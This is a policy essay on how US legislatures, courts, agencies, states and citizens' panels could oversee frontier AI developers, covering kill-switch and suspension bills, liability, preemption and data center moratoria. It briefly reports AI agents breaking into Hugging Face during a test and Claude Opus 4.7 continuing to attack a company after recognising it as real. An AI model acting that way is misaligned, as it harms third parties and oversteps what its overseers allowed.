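Two House bills would create an emergency power specifically for AI. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require government-licensed auditors to audit developers according to the developers' revenue and resources. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

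The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a working way to slow or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

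Anthropic wants a judge to decide. In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* sets out the procedure:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess developers and their models. The developer may pay them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
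2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge may do so only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

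No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. That clause would seem to prevent another order like the one of June 12, although lawyers might argue about whether an export rule "halts" a model.

The word "imminent" limits the draft more than the $1 billion figure does. Suppose evaluators thought a model had a 2 percent chance of escaping control within three years and killing a million people. The expected harm would be 20,000 deaths, but a judge could easily find that the danger was not imminent. The same judge could suspend a model that was likely to help someone injure 60 people next week. A precautionary rule is meant for dangers like the first, which are uncertain, distant and possibly irreversible.

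Even if a developer pays an evaluator the same fee whatever the result, it can still hire a more lenient one next time. The Commerce Department could prevent this by assigning evaluators to companies.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic said the draft was in line with its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. Khan describes the framework as a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The draft matches this only loosely, because failing a test would not be enough for the government to act. In his essay of November 30, Amodei asked for more than the draft offers, including mandatory risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Evaluators on site would probably hear about a problem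 sooner than ones who visit periodically, and blocking training could prevent a dangerous model from being built.

In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a plan that mixed these ideas. It would create a "duty of care", under which the secretary of commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the secretary could also send government auditors to test products, and federal courts might have a role in blocking a release. Warner thought the plan relied too much on reports after an accident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

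### Court orders, agency vetoes and licenses

These proposals leave the decision to a judge or an agency. A third option is to require a developer to get a license, such as the charter in the Sanders–Casar bill, before going ahead.

| | Court order | Agency veto | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for an emergency order, longer for a full hearing | Hours or days | The model waits until someone approves it |
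| Burden of proof | The government must show danger | The developer must obey first and can sue afterward | The developer must show safety |
| Political control | Officials choose whether to ask, and a judge decides | The president's appointees decide | Appointees decide, unless the law makes the regulator independent |
| Likely mistake | A dangerous model keeps running | Officials stop a safe model or punish a critic | Useful models wait, or the regulator approves everything |

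None of the three would reliably stop an accident already in progress. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face over several days, and under Anthropic's draft an evaluator could take three days just to notify the Commerce Department. Only the developer can act fast enough in an emergency, so requiring it to keep a working shutdown system and to use it after a defined warning would probably save more time than giving officials any new power. Public authorities are better placed to decide whether a company may restart a model, release it or train a stronger one.

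For those decisions, Congress could combine an agency's speed with a judge's independence. An agency might suspend a model for 14 days on published grounds, and only a judge could extend the suspension. Requiring the government to prove danger in so short a time would favor the company, which holds most of the evidence. Congress could instead draw on the Senate's duty of care and have the suspension continue unless the developer showed the judge that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would be less demanding than a license, because it would affect only models that officials already had reason to worry about.

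A license is the most precautionary of the three, but its strictness depends on who runs the system. A president who wanted rapid development could appoint regulators who granted every application, just as the president's commerce secretary could decline to veto a model or to go to court. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the regulator a fixed term and letting a court hear complaints that the regulator had ignored the law.

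### Which powers answer to a legislature

The state laws have the clearest democratic basis. Elected legislators passed them and can change them, and voters elect the attorneys general of California and New York, who bring the cases. The EU's rules are one step further from voters. The European Parliament helped write them. Voters do not elect the Commission, but the Parliament approves its members and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote.

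The president, who is elected, has sole control over Executive Order 14409 and the Accord, and can change or abandon either without a vote in Congress. Congress wrote the export laws behind the June 12 order, but officials alone decided to use them against an AI model. Legislators could question Kessler a month later, after customers had their models back, but they could not have approved the order in advance or lifted it themselves without passing a new law.

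The federal bills would give Congress a larger role, but most of them leave the decision to act with the president's appointees. Enacting them may also be difficult. On September 29, the day Trump signed the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI developers. Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

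### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' plan would each replace some state rules on frontier AI with federal ones. Companies would file one set of reports instead of several. Cato argues that a patchwork of state laws harms companies. There is also a democratic argument for a national standard, because most Americans cannot vote in California but its rules for developers based there affect what everyone can use.

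Opponents want Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute warned against exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government.

Earlier attempts at preemption offered states nothing in return. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" because states would lose the ability to act while the country still had no national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, as Sen. Mark Warner's office later recalled. Anthropic's draft is consistent with Amodei's position, since it would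 replace the state rules with a federal system. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often a judge would find a danger "imminent".

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law. He told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and to explain the possible consequences for states' broadband grants. The deadline passed in March 2026 with states still waiting for clarity, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii led a group of senators in introducing a bill to repeal the order, according to his office.

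The timing of the federal law matters as much as its content. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests, hire staff and certify auditors. Khan warns of a gap after the state rules are gone and before the federal ones work. SB 53 is already in force, so the gap would leave the public with less protection than it has now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal agency was enforcing an equivalent one.

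Even a complete federal system would change who could enforce the rules. California's attorney general can sue a developer even if the president opposes AI regulation. If a federal law removed that power and left enforcement to the Commerce Department, a president who opposed the law could make it ineffective by doing nothing. State attorneys general already enforce some federal consumer laws alongside federal agencies. The same arrangement for AI would give companies a single national standard without letting the president alone decide whether it was enforced.

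## Liability, ownership, building permits and citizens' panels

State attorneys general can sue AI developers under existing laws on negligence, defective products and false advertising. Charity law, company law and zoning also give officials some power over developers. Legislators wrote these laws for other problems, so each applies to only part of what a frontier developer does. Citizens' panels would give ordinary people a more direct role, but the panels would have little power unless a government or company agreed to follow their decisions.

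### Carelessness and defective products

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a filter costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so leaving it out would be negligent by Hand's test. This resembles the earlier calculation of when waiting is worthwhile, except that a court makes it after the accident and the victim bears the burden of proof.

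Courts rarely have such exact figures. According to Lawfare, they often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards. A legislature can therefore influence these cases by writing safety duties into law that victims can later cite, even without creating a regulator.

Product liability concerns the product more than its maker's conduct. A victim can argue that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Product liability traditionally covers products, not services, and companies dispute whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

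The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go forward. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the judge separated the chatbot's design features, such as the lack of an age check, from the ideas it expressed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the decision as treating the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The ruling was preliminary and the parties settled before trial, so the case gives other courts limited guidance.

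OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in a group of 12 California cases. It also faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, the company asked again for dismissal in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

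### The Durbin–Hawley bill

Congress could settle the question by law. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems throughout the country. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarizes its main provisions:

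- Victims could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product.
- Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all bring cases.
- A business that used someone else's AI would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent.
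- Companies could not use their contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.
- States could keep stronger protections.

The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own commercial use, so the bill might cover internal deployment. The bill does not tell companies how to design their systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* listed it as still in committee in June 2026.

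After the summer's incidents, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed a second bill, on AI agents that hack computers. It would make developers and operators liable in civil and criminal court (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. The bill would fit the break-in at Hugging Face better than product liability does, because Hugging Face was not using an OpenAI product when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

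### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Seven are Republicans and one is a Democrat, and voters in all eight states elect the attorney general. They accuse the company of misleading customers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, and of creating a public nuisance.

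Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not received a committee vote. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) also quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird replied that she and her colleagues refused to accept that. OpenAI told Common Dreams (*State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*) that it had industry-leading protections for young users and wanted to work with states on rules for every AI company.

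The states suing OpenAI want some orders that go far beyond consumer protection. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas also wants a halt to testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

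Florida sued in June and asked for something similar in September. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without an independent party's approval while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

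If a judge granted these requests, the court order would act as a precautionary permit requirement, although no legislature had voted for one. The states would first have to show that OpenAI had probably broken existing law, but afterward the company would have to satisfy someone else before going ahead. In August, an Iowa-led group of 15 states had made a similar demand in a letter, telling OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The company could lawfully ignore that letter.

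A state court may not be able to restrict AI development outside its state. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law behind Florida's motion provides for orders that apply "throughout the state", while OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. In an earlier federal case, a Hawaii resident asked a court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed it was safe. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That objection is fair if a judge is being asked to design a national licensing system, but much weaker if the judge is deciding whether a company lied to its customers.

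Consumer law is also limited because it mostly concerns what a company tells people. A developer that warned customers about a danger would have a better defense against a deception claim, even if the danger was just as great. In its motion, Florida also uses OpenAI's own warnings as evidence against the company, which may lead other companies to say less about risks.

The financial penalties could still be large. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found one violation for each of a million Floridians, the total could reach $10 billion. By comparison, California's frontier AI law limits a fine to $1 million per violation. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, though the public may never see them if the case settles.

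### Damages larger than a company

The threat of damages encourages a company to be careful only if it could pay them. The economist Steven Shavell showed that a company will ignore any liability beyond its assets, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains. Lawyers call a company that could not pay the damages "judgment-proof".

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance.

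| | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer without insurance | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Developer with $300 billion of insurance | $3.5 billion | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |

The safeguard is worth five times as much to society as it costs. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so paying for the safeguard saves it just $250 million. A company that cared only about profit would not buy the safeguard, even if every court worked perfectly.

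Compulsory insurance would make the safeguard worth buying. In the last row, the insurer charges a premium equal to the damages it expects to pay, so the safeguard lowers the premium from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. Together, that saving and the smaller risk to the developer's own assets exceed the safeguard's price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require the insurance, because a company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

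The insurer would also have to know how much the safeguard helped, which is hard to establish in a safety case. And $300 billion is a very large amount of cover. Hurricane Katrina, one of the costliest disasters in insurance history, cost insurers about $100 billion in today's money.

Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* considers an AI system that kills a million people. American regulators value each prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the harm would total about $13 trillion, more than seven times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of public trading. No company could pay that, and if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

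*Noema*'s article favors strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. The same rule applies to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but the developer still could not pay more than it had. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed letting juries award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays while it still has the money. This works only if a small accident comes first and someone sues over it.

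### Oversight in exchange for protection from suits

Developers also complain that they cannot predict what courts will do. To reduce that uncertainty, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to set standards for developers and check that they meet them. Participation would be voluntary. If a developer took part and met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue it under tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, when a customer misused its models.

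Ball thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to offer the weakest standards. The bodies would supervise companies rather than individual models, so their oversight could cover internal deployment. The elected legislature would create the system, and public officials would license and supervise the bodies.

The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it might not have helped OpenAI when its own agents attacked Hugging Face. It also would not block claims under consumer protection laws, which are central to the states' suits. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar exchange but stalled in committee.

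Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that the exchange depends on courts remaining unpredictable. If legislators made liability clear and fair, a careful company would have little reason to join, so the system's supporters would have a reason to leave the law unclear. Leicht also expects officials to lose expertise as private bodies take over, and cites the credit rating agencies that approved very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

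The worry about courts is justified, because judges develop the law by deciding cases, and immunity would give them fewer to decide. Instead of granting immunity, a legislature could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the company had hidden a danger or that the private body had been lax. The company would get some protection, and courts would keep working out what reasonable care means.

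Leicht's other objection applies to liability in general. Some AI executives seem to believe their next model will transform the world and make them immensely rich and powerful. If they do, the prospect of a lawsuit several years later will not deter them much, and private bodies without police powers could not stop them.

### OpenAI's charitable origins

Officials had more influence over OpenAI's structure because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say in its plan to reorganize as a more conventional business.

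In April 2025, ten former employees asked the two attorneys general to block the plan. They feared that a company able to build AI that outperformed people would no longer be accountable to its public mission. Three Nobel Prize winners supported them, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*.

Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, both elected Democrats, let a revised plan go ahead that October, after OpenAI agreed to conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can require safeguards and halt the release of a model.

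Few American officials have obtained such specific safety commitments from a frontier developer. But they depend on the foundation using its powers, and at the time of the deal nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. The power to halt a release may not cover training or internal tests, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, said there was "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the company was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Even a good governance structure that puts people with such views on a board does not oblige the other directors to act on them.

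The attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI had been a charity and wanted to change its structure. Google, Meta and Anthropic started as ordinary or public benefit companies, so charity law gives officials no similar power over them.

### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic designed its own check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose a majority of its board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticize its near-total secrecy. In July 2026 its governing agreement was not public, the trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders had poorly understood powers to override them.

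Those powers matter more now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company sold 980 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, in its offering of November 19, 2026, so the new investors cannot change the trust alone. They can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares if it slows down. Dario Amodei announced the six-week training delay eleven days after the offering, so going public did not stop the company from slowing down at least a little.

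The listing also made it easier to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need 2 percent of its shares to sue over how it balances profit and purpose. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, 2 percent would cost $35 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. But people who own no shares still cannot sue on these grounds, and neither voters nor Congress chooses the trustees. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust can protect a mission from investors, but it does not make the company accountable to the public.

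### Public shares in AI companies

The public could also own part of the companies. In 2021 Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, which would receive shares worth 2.5 percent of each large company's value every year and pay the proceeds to citizens. After ten years, the fund would own about 22 percent of a company that had been large the whole time. Altman wanted the fund to distribute wealth, and owning shares does not by itself give the public a say over safety.

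The US government bought nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would bring the government money but little influence. A voting stake would give it more control, but also a financial reason to tolerate danger. If it owned 10 percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion and its order to stop a model cut the share price by a fifth, taxpayers would lose $35 billion.

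A "golden share" avoids most of this conflict because it gives its holder a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim to profits. The government received one in 2025, when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel. It lets the president block some plant closures and the relocation of the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could require public consent before a large training run. The terms would have to specify who gives that consent, since a share controlled by the president would leave Congress with no more power than it has now.

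### Refusing a data center

Companies train and run frontier models in data centers, large buildings full of computer chips that use a great deal of electricity and often water. Local governments decide whether most data centers can be built, usually through zoning. Residents can attend the hearings and vote out the officials, so they have more direct influence over these decisions than over most others about AI.

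In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer responded by pursuing the project outside the city limits and changing the design to use a cooling system that needed less water.

Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan, had even less success. Its board refused to rezone farmland for a data center in September 2025. After the developer and landowners sued, the township settled and let construction go ahead. The site became part of Stargate, the program to build data centers for OpenAI. A small township cannot easily afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

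Zoning officials can consider noise, water, traffic and the electricity grid, but they have little authority to ask whether the models inside a building might escape human control, and no way to find out. If enough towns refused permits, they would slow AI development somewhat by making computing power scarcer. The delay would depend on where opposition was strongest and have little to do with how dangerous a model was.

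### The data center moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would extend local refusals nationwide by halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have equipment typical of AI work, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of computers.

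The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them and a way to share the companies' wealth with the public.
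- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each data center.
- New data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The Statement on Superintelligence has the weakness of not saying who decides whether its conditions are met. Under S. 4214, Congress would decide. But a president who supported the moratorium could veto the law ending it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto and let construction resume.

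The list combines AI safety with many other aims. Even if Congress created an excellent system for approving models, construction would still have to wait for agreement on jobs, wealth and union labor. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control might see those as unrelated obstacles. A supporter could answer that communities near data centers have their own reasons to refuse construction, and that including more aims attracts a broader coalition.

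The moratorium is an indirect precaution against loss of control. Existing data centers would keep running, so companies could continue to train models and improve their algorithms on the chips they had, though the ban on upgrades would make this harder over time. To stop companies from building abroad, the bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that meet the whole list, so the export ban would cover most of the world, but it could not prevent China from using Chinese-made chips.

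The bill has one milder provision that would be useful without the rest. The secretary of energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's energy and water use, finances and jobs, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check the figures. By showing which sites have unusual power use, the reports might also help officials find large training runs, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would require.

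### Early experiments in public input

Most voters never get to review a data center, and none vote on how a model should behave. Developers decide that themselves and set out the values a model should follow in documents that some call constitutions. Two companies have experimented with asking the public what those values should be.

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to recruit about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population. Participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers used software that groups people by how they vote, and kept the statements that had support in every group. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

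Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but it later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3.

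The same year, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out democratic methods. The teams found that people's views could change from day to day, and that people with poor internet access were hard to include. In 2025, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in various countries for their views on its rules for model behavior, and changed a few of the rules in response.

Neither company asked participants how much risk of catastrophe they would accept or whether the company should train a stronger model.

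### A council of 100 citizens

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would give the public's choice more force. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans:

1. Members take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years.
2. AI companies, research organizations and members of the public submit constitutions. A public submission needs at least 100,000 signatures.
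3. CAISI analyzes the submissions but does not choose among them.
4. The council selects three, which normally remain in place for two years. CAISI can call the members back sooner if models change enough to make a constitution inadequate.
5. A company that wants federal contracts has to train its models on one of the three.

Companies could refuse and give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same models.

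A group of 100 can differ from the public by chance. If 55 percent of Americans favored a principle, a purely random council would have about an 18 percent chance of lacking a majority for it. Selecting members to match the population by age, region and education would help somewhat. Supporters of such panels care less about matching a poll than about what people conclude after studying a subject together. The seven residents on Cambridge's review board did this kind of study well.

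The council would choose among texts that others had written, many of them from AI companies, and its course materials would come from experts in government and industry. Critics of the industry would need a guaranteed part in the council's training, as they had in Cambridge. Even a good constitution helps only if the model follows it, which no choice of document can guarantee. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, kept attacking a company after it had identified the company as real in its reasoning.

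The council's power would come from federal purchasing, which presidents largely control. In 2026 the Pentagon used the same power to demand fewer restrictions on Claude. If the council picked constitutions that ruled out autonomous weapons, the president might ignore its choices unless Congress had made them binding by law. Congress would also be the council's main link to voters, who could not remove council members.

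### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, think AI companies should set up similar permanent bodies. By mid-2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual posts and more than 300 broader recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had fully or partly adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations. A change of a few words counts the same as a major reform in that figure, so it shows little about how often the board made Meta do something it strongly opposed.

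Yoshino and Lemos recommend that a company be unable to withdraw an oversight body's funding, remove its members without good cause, or rewrite its standards for convenience. The body should publish its reasons and have a duty to act, and the company should have to respond publicly even to advice it may reject. These are sensible protections for any overseer, and Anthropic's trust lacked several of them in July 2026.

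The comparison works best for decisions that a company can reverse. Meta can restore a post that it removed by mistake, and the delay usually does limited harm. An AI board could review whether a company had wrongly banned a customer or broken its own rules on surveillance. But if a company decided to resume a dangerous test, a ruling several weeks later might come too late. For such decisions, the board would need access before the company acted and the power to make it wait.

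## Why elected bodies struggle to hold AI developers to account

An oversight board with early access to models and the power to make a developer wait would probably need a law behind it. Voters would have to elect willing legislators, who would then have to pass the law and fund regulators able to enforce it. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has problems at every step.

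### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies' leaders and investors spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they operate independently of candidates. Two rival networks dominated: Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, and Public First, which wants stricter rules. Leading the Future received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to federal filings cited in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from spending the gift on elections, but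 such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results shortly after the vote. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

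Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost a seat that had looked safe, despite more than $4 million in support.

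The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, so money alone did not decide the race, though nobody can know whether he would have won if both networks had stayed out. Public First may have made a difference in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her primary with its help. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, also won House seats with Public First's support.

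Campaign spending does not reliably win politicians' loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The content of the ads may be a bigger problem for accountability than their effect on the results. Koltai describes two ads funded by Leading the Future, one praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and the other calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Public First's committees used the same approach. A voter who chooses a candidate because of such an ad has expressed no view on AI, but the candidate may still feel indebted to the donors.

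One remedy is to require political groups to name their donors, which Public First's nonprofit arm does not have to do. There is a little evidence that publicity restrains donors. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he dropped a planned $25 million donation. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Neither man would have faced the same pressure if his donations had been secret.

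### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The original law covered systems that help decide whether people get jobs, loans, housing or health care. It required companies to assess the systems' effects and guard against discrimination.

Technology companies and business groups objected to Colorado's AI law from the start. More than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken it (MacCleery, *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, 2026). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department intervened to support xAI. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until a judge had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction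 (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them. Companies must explain a bad result within 30 days, and the person affected can ask for a human to review the decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The new law is broader than the old one in one respect, because it does not exempt small businesses.

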